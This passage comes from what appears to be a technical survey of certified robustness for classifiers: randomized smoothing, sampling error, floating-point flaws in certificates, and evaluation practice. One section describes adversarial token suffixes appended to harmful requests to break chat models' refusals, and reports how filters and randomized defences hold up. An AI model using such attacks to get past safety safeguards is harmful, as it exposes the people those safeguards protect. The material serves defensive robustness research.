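| Linear classifiers for pairs of MNIST digits, exact distance formula | up to 23.2% | up to 0.16% |
| MNIST network with one hidden neuron, β-CROWN verifier | 2.6% | not tested |
| MNIST network with 100 hidden neurons, integer programming | 15.8% | not tested |

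Some of these errors appear only in the thirteenth decimal place, so a stored 8-bit image is unlikely to lie between the computed and true radius. Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius still does not work in general. Jin and colleagues constructed linear classifiers whose computed radius was wrong by up to about 1,000, although the radius was around 3 × 10¹⁶ by their formula.

They recommend interval arithmetic in which the program rounds lower ends down and upper ends up, then reports the lower end of the final range as the radius. With three digits, 2/3 becomes the range from 0.666 to 0.667, and the program reports 0.666. On the random linear classifiers, this reduced the attack's success to zero under both standards.

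Jin and colleagues also report attack success rates of up to 21% against randomized smoothing on MNIST. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce this result. They object that the attack apparently compares simple majorities without a confidence bound, and that it tries many candidates, so some could succeed through sampling luck alone.

The discrete certificate can involve probabilities too small for ordinary floating-point numbers. With 784 bits and a flip rate of 0.2, the probability that every bit flips is about 10⁻⁵⁴⁸. Logarithms can represent such a number, but they introduce rounding errors when the program adds up the regions. Lee and colleagues use large integers instead. At this flip rate, every probability is a whole number divided by 5⁷⁸⁴, so a program can add and compare the numerators exactly. Counting regions only over the changed positions, as Bojchevski and colleagues do, keeps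 these numbers much smaller.

### Classifying every possible copy

Sampling error disappears if a program classifies every possible copy, which the linked split points of Levine and Feizi make affordable for 8-bit images.

Suppose an image has two pixels, 0.25 and 0.75, and each pixel can take five levels from 0 to 1. The possible split points lie halfway between levels, with one extra point above 1. The second pixel's split point is always two places further along the list than the first's, starting again after the last. Each pixel becomes the middle of the piece that contains it, which gives five copies:

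| First split point | Second split point | Copy of the image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.625 | (0.5625, 0.8125) |
| 0.375 | 0.875 | (0.1875, 0.4375) |
| 0.625 | 1.125 | (0.3125, 0.5) |
| 0.875 | 0.125 | (0.4375, 0.5625) |
| 1.125 | 0.375 | (0.5, 0.6875) |

Raising the first pixel from 0.25 to 0.5 changes only the second copy, because 0.375 is the only split point between those values. Changing any one pixel by one level alters exactly one of the five copies. If all five vote for the same class, two such changes leave that class with at least three votes, so the certified ℓ1 radius is 0.5.

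For 8-bit images, the number of copies is 2λ × 255, where λ sets the range of the split points. At the highest noise level that Levine and Feizi tested, this is about 3,090 copies, while the earlier method used 100,000 samples. The average time per CIFAR-10 image fell from 13.44 to 0.41 seconds. Without the fixed offsets between pixels, all pixels would have the same split point, and about 92% of the copies at that noise level would be plain grey.

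Ordinary additive noise does not allow this shortcut. Suppose a base classifier votes for a class when the first pixel exceeds the second by more than 0.4. Adding the same random number to both pixels does not change their difference, so the class's vote share is 1 at (0.8, 0.2) and 0 at (0.6, 0.4). With uniform noise between −0.5 and 0.5, the ℓ1 theorem for independent noise would limit this change to 0.4.

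The next table shows the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at each radius.

| Method | ℓ1 radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 | Radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent uniform noise, sampled copies | 60.4% | 47.1% | 38.6% | 27.1% |
| Linked split points, all copies | 63.1% | 51.3% | 42.7% | 36.5% |

Levine and Feizi also tested independent split points with sampling, to separate the causes of the improvement. Removing the sampling error accounted for most of the improvement at medium noise levels, but the form of the noisy images mattered more at high noise levels. A pixel that has lost its information always becomes 0.5, whereas uniform noise gives it a wide range of values that the network has to learn to ignore.

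The network still uses floating-point arithmetic, but this does not affect the proof as long as the network always gives the same output for the same copy. Copies that an attack does not reach are identical for the original and altered images, so their votes are the same.

### When the guarantee covers only an approximation

Other methods reduce the number of network runs by replacing the vote with something easier to calculate. Their guarantees may cover only an approximation of the deployed classifier, so each method has to be checked for this.

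Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, by Lin and colleagues, replaces the network near the input with a straight-line approximation. It uses this approximation to calculate how Gaussian noise would spread the class scores, then fits a Dirichlet distribution, a simple distribution of class probabilities, to the result. It draws 100,000 samples from that distribution, computes a Clopper–Pearson bound and applies the formula of Cohen and colleagues. The bound is valid for the Dirichlet distribution, but the formula requires the real network's vote share on noisy inputs.

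A classifier and its straight-line approximation can give very different results on noisy inputs. Suppose a classifier returns "spam" when 1 − 20x² is positive, and the input is x = 0. The curve is flat at that point, so the approximation returns "spam" for every noisy copy. With σ = 0.5, the real classifier returns "spam" for only about 35% of them.

Lin and colleagues prove that the error of the Dirichlet step is small when the scores vary little. The proof does not cover the error from the straight-line approximation, and the method does not subtract either error from the radius.

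The paper's results suggest that the errors are large. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, with σ = 0.5, ordinary smoothing had a certified accuracy of 8.4% at radius 0, while the new method reported 85.4%. Ordinary smoothing estimates the real vote share from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, so for roughly three quarters of the images the new method's "lower bound" must be above the true value. These radii therefore don't certify the smoothed network. They don't certify the approximate classifier either, because the straight line changes with the input and the proof doesn't limit that change.

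### Guarantees that hold on average

The fast test of Zargarbashi and colleagues covers the system people would use, but its guarantee is weaker. It adds noise to the input once and approves the prediction if the network's confidence exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, they run the full certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled images and see how often the test approves images that the certificate rejects.

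The calibration has to allow for attacks, which can raise the approval rate. For a limit of 5% false approvals and σ = 0.5, the Gaussian bound lowers the permitted rate on unaltered images to 2.7% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14, 0.4% at 0.5 and 0.08% at 0.75. Because the method adds one false approval to the count as a precaution, a rate of 0.08% requires about 1,200 calibration images even if none of them is falsely approved. This is why the basic version has no ImageNet results at radius 0.75.

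The method also works for text. On AG-News, the full certificate covered 89.3% of texts against one inserted token and 61.8% against three. With the fast test, the figures were 70.7% and 23.9%.

The 5% limit is a share of all inputs, including those the test rejects. On ImageNet at radius 0.14, the test approves 56% of images, so up to 9% of the approved predictions could be false approvals. The limit is also an average over possible calibration sets, and the rate for a particular set can exceed it. In one experiment without an attack, the measured rate was 5.8%.

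Errors can also concentrate in one kind of input. If a class makes up 2% of the data, the test could wrongly approve every attacked image in that class and still stay within the limit. The guarantee assumes the unaltered inputs come from the same source as the calibration images, so it does not hold against an attacker who submits only inputs from the weakest class. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest using the test for monitoring, for auditing large datasets, or for deciding when to run the full certificate.

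## Measuring the gap between certificates and attacks

A certified accuracy of 36% and an accuracy under attack of 42% may come from the same classifier or from two different ones. If they come from the same classifier, its true robust accuracy is between the two figures, and the gap is due to a weak proof, a weak attack or both. If one classifier was trained to be easy to certify and the other to resist attacks, the gap also includes the accuracy lost by training the first for certification, which a better proof would not recover.

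### A network whose true robustness is known

The true robust accuracy of a large network is usually unknown, so the error of a certificate is hard to measure. Lee and colleagues measured the true robust accuracy of their smoothed classifier of black-and-white digits by trying every change of one or two pixels. The table compares this accuracy with the two certificates for the same network and the same votes.

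| Method | One changed pixel | Two changed pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian formula, converted to pixels | 83.0% | 55.7% |
| Discrete bound | 92.1% | 77.4% |
| Exhaustive search | 95.4% | 92.6% |

At two pixels, the Gaussian formula falls 36.9 percentage points short of the search. The discrete bound recovers 21.7 of these points because, unlike the Gaussian formula, it excludes base classifiers that use unrounded noisy values, which this network never receives. The other 15.2 points are digits that the discrete bound fails to certify even though no two-pixel change can flip them.

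Sampling explains little of that remainder. Certifying two pixels requires a true vote share above 96.875%. With 100,000 copies, the confidence bound exceeds that threshold once about 97.04% of the copies agree, so sampling affects only the few digits near it. The remainder exists mainly because the bound uses only the network's vote share. It must therefore hold even for a base classifier whose vote depends heavily on the two altered pixels, whereas a real network draws on the whole digit.

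The discrete bound certifies 97% of the truly robust digits at one pixel and 84% at two. A search at three pixels would involve about 80 million more images per digit, so nobody knows how far this share falls at larger radii. (Even the search is not quite exact, since the vote on each altered image is itself an estimate from random copies.)

Other networks have much smaller gaps. For the film-review classifier that Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues trained with interval bounds, certified accuracy and accuracy under attack differed by less than one percentage point.

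### The part that more samples can remove

Sampling matters more when a program draws fewer copies of each input. Chen and colleagues recalculated the certificates of their harmful-prompt detectors as if they had drawn 10,000 copies of each prompt instead of a million, keeping the observed vote shares fixed. The mean radius fell from 1.64 to 1.39 substitutions with masks and from 1.63 to 1.37 with random tokens.

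A large number of classes also weakens the confidence bounds. The general formula of Cohen and colleagues uses the runner-up's vote share, so it can certify a class that has less than half the votes. With σ = 0.5, if the winner has at least 45% of the votes and every rival has at most 15%, the formula gives a radius of 0.23, while the simpler majority formula gives none. But any of the 999 other ImageNet classes might be the runner-up. If a total error probability of 0.1% is divided equally among bounds on all 1,000 shares, each bound can have an error probability of only one in a million.

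*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of bounds by grouping classes. The method uses a first sample to identify the top class and its main rivals, then treats all the remaining classes as one. An upper bound on the group's total share also holds for each class in it. Only three to five bounds are then needed, so each can have a larger error probability, which makes it tighter. On ImageNet, with 10,000 copies per image, the method worked well at both small and large radii, while each of the two older procedures worked well at only one of these.

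### Probing a classifier with a second noise

A single vote share gives little information about the base classifier, and more samples cannot make up for that. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo et al., 2022) proposes measuring the base classifier's votes under several kinds of noise. The deployed classifier still uses only one kind, so its accuracy does not change.

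Suppose the input is the number 0, the noise is uniform between −1 and 1, and the winning class has 80% of the votes. If an attacker shifts the input by 0.6, the noisy copies lie between −0.4 and 1.6. In the worst case, the class loses the 30% of copies that lie above 1, outside the original range, and the 20% of votes that originally went to other classes all lie in the overlap between the two ranges. The class then has exactly half the votes, so the certified radius is 0.6.

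Suppose a second measurement, with noise between −1.5 and 1.5, gives a vote share of 86.7%. Dissenting votes occupy a length of 0.4 in both this range and the narrower one, so there are none between 1 and 1.5. After a shift of 0.6, the class still has at least 75% of the votes, and the certified radius rises to 1.1.

In this example, the vote share rose when the noise widened. Ettedgui and colleagues prove that for uniform noise in a ball, such a rise always means that the single-noise certificate has slack. When they increased the noise radius by 0.05 for three CIFAR-10 networks, the vote share rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images. This test detects slack but does not measure its size.

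Certificates can be extremely loose in high dimensions. Nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface, so even a small shift moves most of the noisy copies outside the region covered by the original noise. The certificate is computed as if the classifier assigned all those copies to another class. If the rival class occupies only a very thin cone with its tip at the input, the classifier may still assign almost all the copies to the original class, even though the certificate guarantees this for almost none of them.

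Ettedgui and colleagues also prove that using enough different noises would bring the certificate as close as desired to the true value. Their proof divides the space into small cells and measures the votes in each, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the dimension. Even two cells per pixel would require 2⁷⁸⁴ measurements for an MNIST digit. Two noises are enough if the boundary is known to be a cone, but nobody knows the shape of a real network's boundary in advance. Ettedgui and colleagues did not compute improved certificates for real networks.

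### Limiting how fast a score can change

In the worst case for the Gaussian formula, the base classifier's score for a class drops abruptly from its maximum of 1 to 0. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues exclude such jumps by using a Lipschitz constant L for the network's score. The score can change by at most L per unit of ℓ2 distance, so a fall from 1 to 0 takes a distance of at least 1/L.

With two classes, the worst remaining classifier has a straight ramp of that width. If its average score on noisy copies is p, the certified radius R is the solution of

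p = L ∫ Φ(s/σ) ds, with s running from R − 1/(2L) to R + 1/(2L)

As L grows, the ramp becomes a jump and the equation gives the usual R = σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.12 and p = 0.8, the usual radius is 0.101. The radius is larger with a stretch factor of 4 (0.119) or 6 (0.109).

The calculation is sound only if L is a proven upper limit. For a standard network trained with moderate noise, Delattre and colleagues estimated a local stretch factor of 25 by searching near the input, while multiplying the limits of the individual layers gave about 3 × 10¹². The proven value is too large to be useful, and the estimate might be too low. For LiResNet, which was designed to have a small stretch factor, the estimate was 4.8 and the proven limit was 6.

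On CIFAR-10, the Lipschitz-based curve for LiResNet was closer to the model's accuracy under attack than the usual certified accuracy was. Delattre and colleagues describe this result as an explanation of the gap rather than a guarantee, because it relies on estimated factors. They acknowledge that their attack did not target the smoothed classifier directly, so the accuracy under attack is probably too high.

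Bounds based only on vote shares apply to any base classifier, an advantage that these refinements give up. Chen and colleagues could certify a detector built on GPT-4o by sending it altered prompts. A proof that uses a stretch factor would require access to the model's weights and a new calculation whenever the developer changes them.

### Random answers can confuse an attack

Attack-based estimates of robust accuracy can be further from the true value than certified bounds. In the keyboard-typo experiment of Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, HotFlip overstated one network's robust accuracy almost threefold. Smoothed classifiers are especially hard to attack because their predictions are partly random.

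Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack*, attacked smoothed ImageNet classifiers using only the classifiers' output labels. They ran three attacks on 200 photographs, with up to 2,000 requests per image. The changes needed to fool the classifiers were at least 30 times the certified radius.

This factor does not measure the certificate's slack. An attack that receives only labels has very little information about an image with 150,528 values, and smoothing makes that information less reliable. Near the decision boundary, the same image can get different labels on different requests. Maho and colleagues found that all three attacks did worse when the classifier used fewer random copies for each vote, because this makes the labels near the boundary more random. Using fewer copies does not move the boundary of the ideal smoothed classifier, so at least part of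 this apparent robustness comes from the unreliable labels the attack receives.

The settings that gave good certificates were therefore poor defences against these attacks. Large certified radii need strong noise and many copies, but weak noise and few copies hindered the attacks with less loss of accuracy. One network trained with noise of σ = 0.25 had much larger certified radii than an ordinary network smoothed with σ = 0.15, but it was no more robust under attack at about the same accuracy. Against one attack, it was less robust than an ordinary network without smoothing.

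Maho and colleagues also point out that the certificate applies to the ideal vote over all possible copies, while a user receives a vote over a finite sample. Suppose an altered image is inside the certified radius and the correct class has a true vote share of 55%. The ideal vote is correct, but a vote over 100 copies goes to the wrong class about 13% of the time. An attacker who can try repeatedly will soon get a wrong answer, even though the certificate remains valid. A report on a randomized defence therefore has to state how often an altered input must fool the classifier to count as a successful attack.

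### Language models under attack

Chen and colleagues tested defences for three chat models on 50 harmful requests. The attack could append 20 tokens to each request. In one version, the attacker prepared the tokens on an undefended model and then tried them on the defended one. In the other, the attacker had full access to the defended system. The table gives the share of requests that Llama-3-8B refused.

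| Defence | Attack prepared on the undefended model | Attack with full access |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Filter for unusual text | 100% | 0% |
| Safety reminder added to the prompt | 98% | 0% |
| Random token replacement | 100% | 82% |
| Random masking | 100% | 80% |

Across all three models, the deterministic defences fell to 0% under the full-access attack, except for one result of 2%. The randomized defences kept between 62% and 88%.

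The strength of the attack depends on details unrelated to the defence. In tests against the text filter, two mismatches between the attack program and the defended system each reduced the success rate from 88.0% to below 10%. Another variant succeeded on 4%, 42% or 82% of the requests, depending on the random seed. With more computing time, the full attack succeeded on 99.3%. Someone who ran only one of the faulty versions would have concluded that the filter was more than 90% robust.

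Chen and colleagues doubt that the randomized defences are as robust as they appear. Twenty extra tokens are enough to change the meaning of a request, so a safety detector could hardly remain correct against every possible addition. As with Maho and colleagues' images, the randomness probably prevents the attack from finding adversarial changes that exist. The test also counted an answer as a refusal if it contained one of a fixed list of phrases, which weakens the measurements because an answer without such a phrase is not necessarily harmful.

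The certificates from these randomized methods cover far fewer than 20 tokens. For the GPT-4o detector, they cover an average of only 2.02 substitutions anywhere in the prompt. Chen and colleagues also report an average of 6.41 for a Llama-3-8B detector in a setting meant to represent added text, where the first ten tokens of the request are fixed and free of noise, and 20 repetitions of a padding string follow the request. The 6.41 counts substitutions anywhere after the first ten tokens, and does not mean that an attacker can append any six tokens without changing the detector's output.

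This radius also depends heavily on the noise level. It was 3.72 when the noise replaced 10% of the tokens, 6.41 at 25% and 11.47 at 50%. At 100% it was infinite, because the detector receives no information from anything after the first ten tokens. No change after that point can affect the detector's output, even added text that changes what the user is asking for.

Subtracting the certified figures from the attack results would make no sense, because the attack results measure refusals by chat models, while the certificates apply to separate detectors that use the very low threshold described earlier. The permitted input changes also differ.

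On long prompts, most of the shortfall in certified robustness comes from the noise. For the requests repeated five times, the average certified radius was 7.98 substitutions below the limit that Chen and colleagues estimated by hand. Even a perfect detector would fall 6.64 substitutions short because of the noise, and the remaining 1.34 come from the real detector's errors and the limited number of samples.

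### The price of provability on CIFAR-10

Networks trained for certificates can also be compared with networks trained against attacks, and image classifiers provide the clearest data. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trained both kinds with the same seven-layer architecture. Each colour value could change by at most 2 or 8 levels, limits usually written as 2/255 and 8/255.

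| Training and largest change | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| For certificates, 2 levels | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.4% |
| Against attacks, 2 levels | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| For certificates, 8 levels | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.8% |
| Against attacks, 8 levels | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |

The verifier certified almost no images for the networks trained against attacks, although it had up to ten minutes per image. It splits each problem into cases, and for these networks too many cases remain when the time runs out. The networks' true robust accuracy could therefore be anywhere from nearly zero to their accuracy under attack.

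For networks trained for certificates, the looseness of the proof matters much less. Over six training runs at 8 levels, accuracy under attack averaged 36.4% and certified accuracy 35.1%, so even a perfect verifier could add only about 1.3 points. The main loss is on unaltered images, where the certifiable network's accuracy is 23 points lower than that of the network trained against attacks. At 2 levels, this loss is about 7 points, and a better proof could add up to 6 points of certified accuracy.

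The loss on unaltered images comes from training the network to have tight interval bounds. De Palma's method starts from a loss function that mixes an attack with such a bound. For each image, let m be the correct class's lead over a rival after an attack, and let b be the lowest lead that interval arithmetic allows. The network trains on

(1 − α)m + αb

With m = 2, b = −6 and α = 0.1, the result is 1.2. A larger α puts more weight on the bound, which makes the network easier to certify but usually less accurate.

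De Palma adds a teacher, a second network already trained against attacks. The new network learns to produce internal features close to the teacher's, even when an attack changes the image. At 2 levels, this raised accuracy on unaltered images from 79.8% to 81.6% and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%. At 8 levels, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 54.1% to 55.2%, while certified accuracy hardly changed.

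De Palma describes the results as a new state of the art for networks built from standard ReLU layers, which set negative values to zero. At 8 levels, networks designed to have a small stretch factor reach higher certified accuracy, and De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have a fundamental limitation there. The teachers have the same small architecture as the networks they teach, so stronger attack-trained networks exist.

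### Tuning and random seeds

A method can look better simply because its developers tuned it more carefully. Most training settings that improve certified accuracy also reduce accuracy on unaltered images. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, argue that researchers should report a curve of the best trade-offs between the two for each method, rather than results from a single network.

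An automatic search tuned four methods, with 300 trials for each method and benchmark. Nearly all the published results were worse than some point on the new curves. At 2 levels on CIFAR-10, an older method gained almost 6 points of accuracy on unaltered images over its best published result. SABR, a newer method, gained more than one point in both accuracies.

At 8 levels, the curves of the four methods were close together. The oldest method, plain interval bound propagation, was among the best for users who value accuracy on unaltered images. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress for changes of this size has stalled, and that earlier papers exaggerated the advantage of newer methods by comparing them with poorly tuned older ones.

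They also criticise the common practice of tuning on the test images. They followed it in their main experiments for comparability, then repeated the search on CIFAR-10 with part of the training data held back for tuning. The curves were worse in every case. Each certificate for a test image remains valid, but the average for new images is likely to be lower than the published figures.

Apparent progress may also come from luck in training. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in their random seeds. All ten classified about 99.5% of the test images correctly. At one perturbation size, the share of 100 test images that a verifier could certify averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. For networks that detected frost in photographs of the surface of Mars, the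 largest standard deviation was 11.8 points. Both standard deviations exceed 9.85 points, the largest improvement that Le and Cao found in 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which gave a confidence interval.

The comparison is less damaging to the 11 papers than it looks, because Le and Cao trained their networks without any method for making them certifiable, and De Palma's certifiable networks varied far less. For changes of 2 levels, the 95% confidence interval for the mean certified accuracy of De Palma's networks over six runs was ±0.24 points, small enough to support the gain of 0.9 points from the teacher. At 8 levels the interval was ±0.5 points, wider than the claimed gain of about 0.2.

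The small number of test images also matters in the Mars results. If each of 100 images passed or failed independently in each network, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 5 points. Five of the six values that Le and Cao report for Mars are between 4.9 and 6.3, so testing more images might reduce them considerably. Such chance variation cannot explain the 28.9 points on MNIST, where networks that did well on one half of the images also did well on the other, with a correlation of at least 0.966. On the Mars images, the correlation was as low as 0.311.

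The changes in the Mars experiment were also tiny, at most 0.0009. If pixels range from 0 to 1, this is less than a quarter of the step between 8-bit levels, so the certificates would cover no stored 8-bit image other than the original.

### What a fair report states

A report that compares certified accuracy with accuracy under attack should state the classifier, perturbation set and test inputs used for each number, and how it counts abstentions.

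Certified accuracy can exceed accuracy under attack when the two are measured on different test inputs, though this is impossible on the same inputs. In De Palma's comparison of students and teachers, one network for Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, has a certified accuracy of 32.6% and an accuracy under attack of 32.3%. The attack ran on the full test set, but De Palma limited the slow verifier to the first 500 images and states this below the table. On the full test set, certified accuracy averaged 27.6%.

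A less visible error comes from comparing certificates and attacks that use different perturbation sets. Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, present a defence that they say narrows the gap between certificates and attacks, but their certificates limit the ℓ2 distance and their main attacks limit the ℓ∞ distance. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels is an ℓ2 change of 1.74, so the 56.7% certified accuracy they report at ℓ2 radius 0.5 does not cover that attack. The relevant figure is the certified accuracy at radius 1.74, which must lie between the 23.4% they report at radius 1.5 and the 12.5% at radius 2. Even this comparison is unfavourable to the certificate, because an ℓ2 ball of that radius also contains many changes that the ℓ∞ attacker cannot make.

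For malware detectors, attacks and certificates often involve changes of different sizes. Several published attacks change far more bytes than the *RS-Del* certificates cover, so whether they succeed is little evidence of how loose those certificates are.

Abstentions affect both figures. Suppose a smoothed classifier abstains on 100 of 1,000 test inputs and certifies 600 correct predictions. Its certified accuracy is 60%, but excluding the abstentions would raise it to 67%. An attack can also cause an abstention without contradicting a certificate. With σ = 0.5 and a vote share of 95%, the certified radius is 0.82. After a change of 0.8, the vote share may be as low as 51.8%. The ideal classifier still gives the same answer, but a program that draws 1,000 copies and requires 99.9% confidence in a majority will usually abstain. Whether this counts as a successful attack depends on what the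 system does after abstaining. For example, the attack succeeds if a spam filter delivers every message on which it abstains.
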